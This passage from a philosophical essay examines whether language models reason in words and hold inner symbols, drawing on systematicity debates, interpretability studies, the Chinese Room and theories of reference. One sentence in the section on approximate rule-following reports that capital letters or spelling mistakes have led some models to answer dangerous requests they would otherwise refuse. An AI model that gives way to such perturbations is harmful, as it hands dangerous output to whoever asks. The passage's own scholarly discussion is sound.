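In a more recent comparison, on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting scored 54.8 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the second arrangement also condensed long histories and outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserved. It shows how much performance depends on keeping intermediate results, but not that those results have to be in words.

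### Why writing extends what a network can compute

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. A model with eighty layers can carry out at most about eighty operations in sequence before it must produce a token, however hard the question is. The software then feeds that token back in, and the model runs through its layers again, this time able to start from the result it has just written.

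Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone describes a thousand swaps. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed stack of layers. If it can instead write down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last order it wrote.

Millière and Buckner note that a transformer, the standard design for language models, provably can't solve some problems without help of this sort. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Most theorists think such a circuit can't track the cups through an unlimited number of swaps. If the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem (as its square or cube, say), a transformer can solve every problem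 that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results concern what some setting of the weights could do. They don't establish that training will find that setting, or how many swaps a particular model can track.

Under this explanation, the steps must record a partial result in a form the network can use again, but that form doesn't have to be English.

### Steps that mean nothing, and steps without words

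Some steps help even though they record nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained a small network on a version of the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The network could solve harder cases if it produced a row of dots before it answered. Each dot adds a column of activity through the layers, and the network can use the extra columns to check many combinations at once. The dots don't give the network a longer sequence of operations, because they can't pass on a partial result. The network learned to use the dots only with special training, which may be why dots had not helped PaLM.

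In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's research group trained networks to find routes through mazes by first writing out the steps of a search procedure. Some of the networks learned from steps that belonged to a different maze. They did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar types of maze. So text that looks like reasoning may help a network without being the reasoning that leads to the answer. But these networks were small and did only one task, so the finding may not extend to the steps a large model writes in a mathematical proof.

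A network can also reason without producing tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues took GPT-2, an early language model, and fed the numbers from its last layer straight back in as input instead of turning them into a word. On logic puzzles that required a search through many possible routes, this version got 97 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for the version that wrote its steps. One likely reason is that a list of numbers can keep several routes open, whereas a word commits the model to one. On school arithmetic, the wordless version got 34 per cent right, compared with 43 per cent with written steps and 16.5 per cent with no steps.

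Hao and colleagues still used words in training. They started with written solutions and replaced the steps with numbers a few at a time. Without this gradual replacement, most of the benefit disappeared.

Other networks reason in repeated passes without ever having been trained on words. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) discusses small networks that solve coloured-grid puzzles from the first ARC test, including one that repeatedly runs its own state through the same layers. According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), the vocabulary of such networks consists of ten colours and two special symbols. These networks are narrow, though. Before a network attempts a puzzle, the researchers train it on that puzzle's own examples and a thousand variations of them.

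Much of the benefit of reasoning in words seems to come from repeated computation and a place to keep intermediate results, and words are one way to provide both. They are convenient for a model trained on text because its training data includes millions of worked solutions, from which it has learned to predict what usually follows a half-finished one.

### Having a language and having read what people wrote

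Language could help a machine because it is a good medium to think in, or because people happen to have recorded what they know in it. Rothschild concedes that studying language models can't separate these two effects, because a model learns English and learns about the world from the same sentences. To a degree, children also learn both together.

In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small networks on simple stories that used only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. The networks wrote fluent, mostly coherent stories but had almost no information about anything beyond the world of those stories. This suggests that a network can command a language without being able to reason generally, though networks so small might not have reasoned well after any training.

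In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 adults played unfamiliar video games. Some learned only from playing, while others also read advice from an earlier player, such as a warning about which objects were deadly. The advice helped players avoid dangerous moves and make important discoveries sooner. Everyone could speak and think in English, so the difference came from the advice.

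The same experiment included a computer model that represented the rules of a game as short programs rather than in English, and used a language model only to interpret advice and to write its own. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a general picture of the mind. A language model translates a sentence such as "Josh won the match" into a line of code, and a separate program works out what is probably true given that line and its other information. Such a system learns a great deal through language but reasons in a different format, much as Fodor supposed people do.

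The success of language models is compatible with either picture. It even fits Fedorenko and colleagues' view that language serves mainly to pass knowledge on, since a model trained on text has received more knowledge this way than any person could. Rothschild could reply that people could pass on so much only because sentences are compact, and that a network would have learned far less from a video archive of the same events. That seems right, but it supports the view that language is a means of storing and sharing what people have worked out. Showing that a model also reasons in language requires looking at what the network does between reading one word and writing the next.

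## Manipulating symbols and forming new expressions

Manipulating symbols by rule means building new strings of symbols from old ones, based only on their shape and order. For example, a system might follow the rule that whenever it has a line of the form "if X, then Y" and another line that is just X, it writes Y. The following example applies this rule to three lines of invented words.

1. If dax, then wug.
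2. If wug, then fep.
3. Dax.
4. Wug. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. Fep. (From lines 2 and 4.)

Nobody needs to know what "dax" means to reach line 5. But suppose it means that it is raining, "wug" that the pitch is wet and "fep" that the match is off. If the first three lines are true, the last must be true as well. So a machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can still get from truths to further truths. (John Searle objected that such a machine would not understand any of them.)

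In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a theory of intelligence on the manipulation of symbols. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a changing collection of symbol structures and has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. A symbol designates a thing if having the symbol lets the system affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action (quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*). By "sufficient" they meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system" (quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*).

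If the claim about necessity is true, researchers should find symbols inside a capable language model. In one sense this is trivially true, because the model runs on a digital computer, which stores numerals and changes them by rule. But those numerals stand for the strengths of connections, not for Alice or France. The hypothesis is interesting only if the network also has symbols for the things its sentences mention.

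In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor made a similar claim about minds. He held that believing that it is raining involves having an inner sentence with that meaning, and that reasoning transforms such sentences by rules like the one above. He also argued that nobody could learn a first language without already having an inner one. To learn "dog", a child has to work out that the word applies to dogs, which requires already being able to represent dogs. This argument is controversial because it seems to imply that children are born able to represent nearly everything they will ever have a word for.

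Fodor's view is that belief requires inner symbols but not a spoken language. A language model might be fluent and still have no inner symbols.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the 1980s many psychologists became interested in connectionism, which tries to explain the mind with neural networks instead of rules and symbols. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that networks could not explain why thought is systematic.

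Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands it can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbol system might represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. This requires those four symbols and a way of arranging them, which is all the system needs to represent the second sentence as I(b, c, a). Similarly, if the system can replace "a" with "someone", it can infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and it can make the same inference whoever the people are.

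A network need not have any part that stands for Ann. It might represent each whole sentence by a pattern of activity that shares nothing with the others. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to store it is as a list. But a list of three sentences would be just as easy to store, so storing the language as a list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four.

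Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why nobody who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" is baffled by "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Their explanation required representations with parts, and operations that are sensitive to how the parts are arranged. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) notes, they also allowed that a network might implement a system with these representations and operations.

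This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no such parts and operations, it doesn't explain systematic thought. If it has them, it is only a way of building a symbol system, as a silicon chip is a way of building a word processor, and it is the symbols that explain systematic thought.

### The connectionists reply

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn usually replied either that people are less systematic than the pair claimed or that specialised networks are more systematic than they claimed. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded some of the first point. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) lists the exceptions they allowed, including idioms and words like "good", which contributes something different to "good knife" and "good friend".

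The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took up the harder task of showing how a network could have structured representations. Networks represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector.

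Smolensky's solution was to give each position in a structure a vector too. The network multiplies the vector for each word by the vector for its role, and adds up the products:

cats × subject + chase × verb + dogs × object

The multiplication is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A small example shows why this preserves order. Suppose the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the first position is [1, 0] and the second is [0, 1]. Then "CA" is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1], which is [3, 1], while "AC" is [1, 3]. The first number in the result shows which letter came first. In a realistic network the vectors are long and every number in the total depends on every word, so no single unit stands for "cats", but a simple calculation can still recover which word played which role.

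Smolensky denied that this made the network a mere implementation. He thought that networks only approximate symbol systems, so a description in terms of symbols is approximately true of them, as Newton's physics is of planets. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a network *can* have this structure but doesn't have to, so networks still don't explain why minds are always systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that Smolensky had accepted part of this argument, agreeing that systematicity comes almost automatically in a symbol system but takes a good deal of ingenuity to achieve in a network.

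For a long time, most networks with this sort of structure had it because people designed it in. Researchers can now train an ordinary network on examples and then look for such structure.

### Following a variable through a small network

Computer programs use variables, which are symbols that stand for whatever value the program has given them. If a program contains the lines a=3, b=a and c=b, then c is 3. An ordinary computer keeps each value at an address in its memory and looks it up, but a transformer has no built-in addresses of this kind. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to find the values of variables in such programs and then traced how it did so.

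Each program had sixteen assignments, and the network had to give the value of the variable named on the last line. The chain of assignments leading to that value was up to four steps long, and every program also contained other chains as distractions. After training on 450,000 programs, the network answered more than 99.9 per cent of new ones correctly.

To trace a value, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for instance from 3 to 7, and ran the network on the altered program. They then copied pieces of the resulting activity into a run on the original program. If copying a piece made the network answer 7, that piece was carrying the value. Suppose that a=3, b=a and c=b come partway through a program, after some unrelated lines. The findings suggest this sequence:

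1. On the line a=3, the activity at the token "3" comes to record both the number 3 and the name "a".
2. On the line b=a, about halfway up the network's twelve layers, attention copies the 3 to the "a" on the right-hand side. The activity there now records 3 together with the name "b".
3. On the line c=b, attention in a slightly higher layer copies the 3 again, and the activity at the "b" on the right records it together with the name "c".
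4. On the last line, the network matches the "c" in the question to the place that records "c" and 3. The final layer passes the 3 to the last token, and the network outputs it.

The number and the name occupy different parts of the network's activity. Swapping only the number's part changed the answer as expected 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name's part did so 87 per cent of the time. One attention head (a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens) worked on both the second and third steps of a chain. This suggests that the network reuses an operation rather than simply having learned a separate trick for each chain length.

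At first the network learned only that the answer is always a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its score to 56 per cent because long chains tended to start near the top. It learned to follow chains only later, and it kept using the first-line shortcut. If a=3 is the first line of the program, the trained network usually sends the 3 straight to the end and skips the steps in between. Both methods give the same answer here, so nobody could tell from the answer which one the network used.

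Wu and colleagues' account is incomplete because their method lost track of the value partway through four-step chains, even though the network still answered correctly.

### Why a network would learn a general rule

Fodor and McLaughlin complained that nothing forces a network to be systematic. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) offers the partial answer that varied training data can force it to be.

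Li and Webb's networks were given an example such as "lamp river lamp" followed by "chair moon", and had to supply "chair". If the example was "lamp river river", the right answer was "moon". The words here stand in for arbitrary tokens, and the right answer depended on whether the example's third token repeated the first or the second. A network might solve this by using an internal marker for each pattern, whatever the tokens. To test for such markers, they replaced the activity typical of one pattern with the activity typical of the other. If the network then gave the other pattern's answer, it was using the marker.

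With a vocabulary of 50 words, the swap never worked when the network first became accurate. With 500 words or more, it worked nearly every time. With 100 words, it worked 5 per cent of the time if the training data contained two patterns, and 95 per cent if it contained ten. The networks with small vocabularies could answer ordinary test questions correctly by using statistics about particular words. Li and Webb showed this by training some networks on data in which each word always played the same role, then reversing the roles. Networks with small vocabularies failed, while those with large vocabularies performed as well as before.

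The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that look useful for handling symbols, and the markers still appeared. They appeared even in a plain network without attention, though it took about twice as long to learn the task.

These results explain why a network might stop relying on lists. Once there are too many combinations to store, training favours a method that treats the parts separately. Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly object that this explanation depends on the network's history, and that a network trained on less variety would still be able to think some thoughts but not closely related ones. But human minds have a history too, and if people are systematic because evolution or childhood exposed them to enough variety, there may be no deeper explanation to find.

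Li and Webb's strings had no meaning and belonged to no natural language, so at least this small part of symbol manipulation seems to need varied strings of symbols but not a natural language.

### Symbols inside general language models

Wu's network only looked up variables, and Li and Webb's did little more than complete patterns. A general language model is trained on text about many subjects, not mainly on puzzles of this kind. Finding similar mechanisms in such a model is better evidence about the systems people talk to, though the mechanisms are less tidy.

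Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked for the name of Bob's city. To answer, the model has to keep Bob with Thailand and Alice with France. Feng and Steinhardt found that it does this by adding matching markers, which they call binding vectors, to the words that belong together:

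- activity at "Alice" = Alice + first marker for people
- activity at "France" = France + first marker for places
- activity at "Bob" = Bob + second marker for people
- activity at "Thailand" = Thailand + second marker for places

When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the place whose marker matches his. If this is right, swapping the markers on the two places should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, though the text is unchanged. In LLaMA, an open model from Meta, the swap reduced accuracy from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the markers on the people as well restored the original pairs and returned accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors instead made almost no difference to accuracy.

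Markers from one task also worked in others, so they aren't tied to people and cities. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways models find the right item: by the position of its group in the text, by looking for the group that contains the name in the question, and by following a pointer directly to the item.

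Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a passage when its answers agree with the passage, but they call this only a convenient notation. The markers show that the model keeps track of who goes with what, which it would need to do if it had beliefs about Alice and Bob.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama3-70B, a newer and larger model, the kind of pattern puzzle that Li and Webb later used. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers replace each word with a marker for its role in the pattern, such as A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the word that has this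 role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by disabling more and more of them. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled other heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them before the probability fell that far. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the first of the three groups and applied the pattern in another way, so they aren't a complete guide to what happens in a large model.

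McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's products of words and roles in seven language models, and examined one of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, in most detail. GPT-OSS did arithmetic, judged simple logical arguments, worked out what short computer programs would return, and rewrote sentences. For each task, they replaced the model's internal activity for the input with vectors calculated from an explicit list of words and roles. If the model had been relying on something else, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

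McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of expressions. Given "−2 + 3 × −4", the model should answer −14. After they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", it should answer −34. Edits of this type succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite" so that the model continued as if the economists were the polite ones. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90 per cent.

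McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model combines words and roles in a regular way or just has a longer list, with unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They left some pairs of words and roles out when they fitted their equations, and could then predict the vectors for the missing pairs much better than chance. This should be impossible if the vectors are unrelated. The exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS, where the predictions were not clearly better than chance.

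The necessity half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis has done better than many people expected when neural networks overtook programs built from explicit rules. In the cases researchers have examined closely, capable models have something like symbols inside. But these are simple tasks in which the researchers already knew what roles to look for, and an edit that works nine times in ten leaves a tenth of the behaviour unexplained. McCoy and colleagues conclude that Smolensky was right and that the models are approximately symbolic.

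### Known words in new combinations

Inner structure would be of little use if a model could only handle combinations that appeared in its training data. Testing a general language model on new combinations is hard because its training text contains examples of nearly every construction in English. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial sets of sentences and hold back certain combinations for testing.

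The easier test puts a known word into a known structure where it has never appeared. For example, a network that has met "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences must interpret a sentence in which someone sees a hedgehog. The harder test uses a new structure. For example, a network that has seen "the cat on the mat" must interpret "the cat on the mat in the hall by the door". Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do almost perfectly on the easier test and fail almost completely on the harder one. They add that some of the failures may come from the notation used for the answers. When researchers removed misleading regularities from that notation without changing its meaning, transformers did considerably better on new structures.

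In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to train a network to combine familiar words in new ways. Each exercise used a miniature language in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs, then "blicket" presumably means "three times". The network then has to interpret "kiki blicket" after seeing "kiki" only on its own, as the word for a green disc. The words changed their meanings from one exercise to the next, so memorising them did not help. Lake and Baroni called the method meta-learning because the network learns how to work out a new language from a few examples.

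Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to people, who interpreted the new phrases correctly about 81 per cent of the time. The network scored about 82 per cent and made some of the same mistakes. A second version of the network, which had not learned to copy human errors, seemed perfectly systematic. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this second version on a hundred newly generated phrases in the same miniature languages, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. It interpreted a phrase of the form "green surround green after green thrice" correctly, but often failed if the first "green" became "red". Accuracy also varied with the colour a new word stood for. On one phrase, the network was right 62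 per cent of the time when the new word meant green and 16 per cent when it meant yellow.

The network was just as limited with repetition. Its training exercises included rules that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn a rule that repeats the disc nine times or one that produces it only once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rule that produced four discs, these networks could not reliably handle four, although their training included three and five.

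This is strong evidence that the network had not learned repetition as a general operation. It is weaker evidence that the network differs from people, since nobody has tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would have no trouble repeating something four times, which seems right. Their more basic objection is that even perfect scores would show only that the network behaves systematically, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why it does.

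Both studies used a small network trained on one kind of exercise. The supplement to Lake and Baroni's paper also reports that GPT-4, a general model, scored 58 per cent on their task in 2023. Models have since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so the old score is weak evidence about current ones. GPT-OSS, released in 2025, put 94 per cent of McCoy and colleagues' sentences into the passive. The sentences included unlikely examples such as "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener".

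Networks with regular inner structure can still fail on new combinations, and McCoy and colleagues suggest a reason. In some older language programs, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" came out close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. A network may likewise have a regular structure only for the combinations in its training data. Training on trillions of words covers far more of them.

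### Sentences that nobody has written before

In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that statistics about words could not capture grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are also ungrammatical. Neither string was likely to have occurred before, so he reasoned that a statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English.

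Modern language models can tell such cases apart. Given "The keys to the cabinet", they assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe a stricter experiment, in which models were trained only on text where the verb came right after its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated the two. When other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, the model got the agreement wrong, so it had been using that information. Millière and Buckner point out that none of this shows that children learn grammar the same way, because models get vastly more language than any child hears.

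Researchers can also measure how much of a model's output is new, for example by searching the training text for each sequence of words it writes and comparing the grammatical structure of each sentence with those in the training text. Griffiths and colleagues cite such a study of GPT-2, an early model whose training text was small enough to search. About 67 per cent of GPT-2's sentences had a structure found in no training sentence. Its sequences of words were new about as often as those in human-written text.

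A sentence can also be new because it is ungrammatical, like "the dog are barking", but most of GPT-2's new sentences were grammatical, even when they were false. The productivity that linguists attribute to people goes further because it is unlimited. A speaker can always extend a sentence by adding another person's opinion of it, as in "Ann doubts that Jerry knows the match is off". Many networks do worse as sentences get longer, but so do people, who can rarely understand "the rat the cat the dog chased bit squeaked". If limited memory excuses people's failures, it may also excuse some of the networks' failures.

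The ability to form new sentences also distinguishes a language model from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Block's machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass Turing's test just by looking up replies. Block concluded that good conversation does not prove intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a machine produces its replies.

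A real machine could not work like this, because the store would be too big. If only ten words would make sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sensible conversations a hundred words long, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A language model with a trillion weights could store only a tiny fraction of those conversations. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can memorise only a limited amount and that they write things that aren't in their training text.

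This doesn't refute the subtler sceptical claim that a model blends stored examples and succeeds only on questions similar to those it has seen. That describes Lake and Baroni's network quite well, but not Wu's, at least when it follows a chain of variables. Large models probably do some of both, and Block was right that we can't tell which they are doing from their replies alone.

### Is approximate rule-following enough?

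People don't always follow rules of logic reliably either. Many people would accept the argument "All birds breathe. Robins breathe. So robins are birds" because its conclusion is true. But it has the same form as "All birds breathe. Dogs breathe. So dogs are birds", which nobody would accept. Griffiths and colleagues report that knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid.

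Yang and colleagues found a possible cause in Llama3-70B. Its markers for roles in a pattern kept some trace of the particular words, so they were not completely abstract. If a marker for A keeps a trace of "robin", the model's associations with robins can affect a step that should depend only on A. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human brain may also process symbols in this approximate way.

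Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that this confuses competence with performance. A man who once had a bad experience with someone called Bill may stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because the memory gets in the way, but he still has the ability to understand the sentence. On this view, people have an exact underlying system, and tiredness, distraction and prejudice interfere with it.

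Some errors do look more like interference than others. A person who accepts the argument about robins has been misled by something relevant to birds, and can usually see the mistake when the argument is about dogs instead. A network that does worse when a word means yellow is harder to excuse in this way. Griffiths and colleagues note that large models have similar weaknesses. Capital letters or spelling mistakes have led some to answer dangerous requests they would otherwise have refused.

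But a model's defender can also appeal to a more exact underlying system, for which there is evidence in one case. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop. It got every word right in 71 per cent of sentences. When they replaced that activity with a version they had calculated by multiplying each word exactly by its role, the network got 96 per cent of sentences right, although it had never trained on that version. The network had evidently learned to rely on a regular structure that GPT-OSS realises only roughly. McCoy and colleagues don't assume that this roughness is a defect, since it may help a model deal with the parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

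If belief required manipulating inner symbols without error, it would be doubtful whether people have beliefs, too. Fodor could say that belief requires only an exact system beneath the errors, but he inferred that system from what people can say and understand. Nobody has yet been able to edit a single word in a person's thought, as McCoy and colleagues did in GPT-OSS, and see whether the person's answer changes to match.

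## Whether a system trained on text can refer to things in the world

The rule that led from "Dax" to "Fep" works equally well if "dax" means nothing. Something similar is true of the symbols researchers have found inside language models. When researchers edit the state for "polite" and the model's output changes to match, they show that one part of the network affects another, but not what connects that state to polite people.

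Suppose that a teacher, a parrot and a language model each produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". At least three different things might be true in each case:

- The text has meaning, so that "Paris" in it refers to the city.
- The producer means something by the text, as the teacher does when she tells her class a fact.
- The producer has internal states that are about Paris, whether or not it is producing sentences at the time.

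An atlas contains words that refer to Paris, but it means nothing by them. A homing pigeon from Paris may have internal states about its home there, though it has no words. Ordinary grammar hides the differences between containing words that refer to something, meaning something by them, and having internal states about it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to think of the program as an intentional speaker.

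### The Chinese Room

In the 1980 paper that attacked McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and a rulebook in English tells him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions about them, and passing back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

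According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and papers. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single region of their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his head would now hold two systems, an English-speaking one that doesn't understand Chinese and another that does. Searle thought this assumed that the second system understands. The argument tends to stall here because each side relies on an intuition that the other lacks.

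The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument gives the computer a camera and moving limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera or that the symbols he sent back moved an arm. He added that anyone who gives this reply concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough, since the robot also has causal relations with the world.

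A third reply supposes that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes arranged like the neurons. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Others objected that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour, and should judge machines the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

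Searle's story vividly illustrates that someone can follow rules for producing sentences without knowing what the sentences are about. It is less useful for deciding whether a system's internal states are about anything, because Searle never explained what understanding is. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make this criticism in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) and turn to a narrower question that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990.

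### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters. A person who already speaks English might eventually break the code, because her English words are connected to things. A system with no first language would keep moving from one string of characters to another without learning what any of them means. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is the question of how symbols get a meaning of their own and not just one that people read into them.

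Stevan Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem was to connect some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting the word "horse" to a stored image only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain why the image is about horses. They think the same problem arises for language models, which work with vectors instead of symbols.

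In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It has encountered only the signals, never the objects they describe, such as coconuts. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, and argued that the octopus could not learn this relation from the forms alone.

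They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if a castaway asked for, say, instructions for building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, which counts against this prediction. In their own version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus still doesn't seem to be talking about coconuts, so the intuition doesn't depend on it making mistakes.

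### Words with a history

Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but anyone who has heard of him can refer to him. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by appealing to facts outside the speaker's mind, a view called externalism. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, sets out Kripke's version. Someone gives a thing a name, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and later speakers who use the name refer to that thing, even if they can't describe it correctly.

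Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to machines. They imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving arithmetic incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though almost everything he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke refers to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

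A language model could learn a name from the same sentence that a person learns it from. Bender and Koller worried that a model receives only forms, but the forms in its training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model can detect those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, not on whether it has seen or touched what it writes about. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

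Kripke thought that repeating a name was not enough to refer to its bearer. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor. To keep the original reference, he must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker he learned it from did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, notes that Putnam set a similar condition.

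In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that every meaningful use of a word depends on intentions. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, but they think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to unambiguous words, arguing that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which one she is using.

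Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about their intentions. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat". They offer several reasons for thinking that nothing comparable happens in a language model:

- The software converts "bat" into the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Training teaches the model only which tokens are likely to follow others.
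- The software picks tokens partly at random, so the model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

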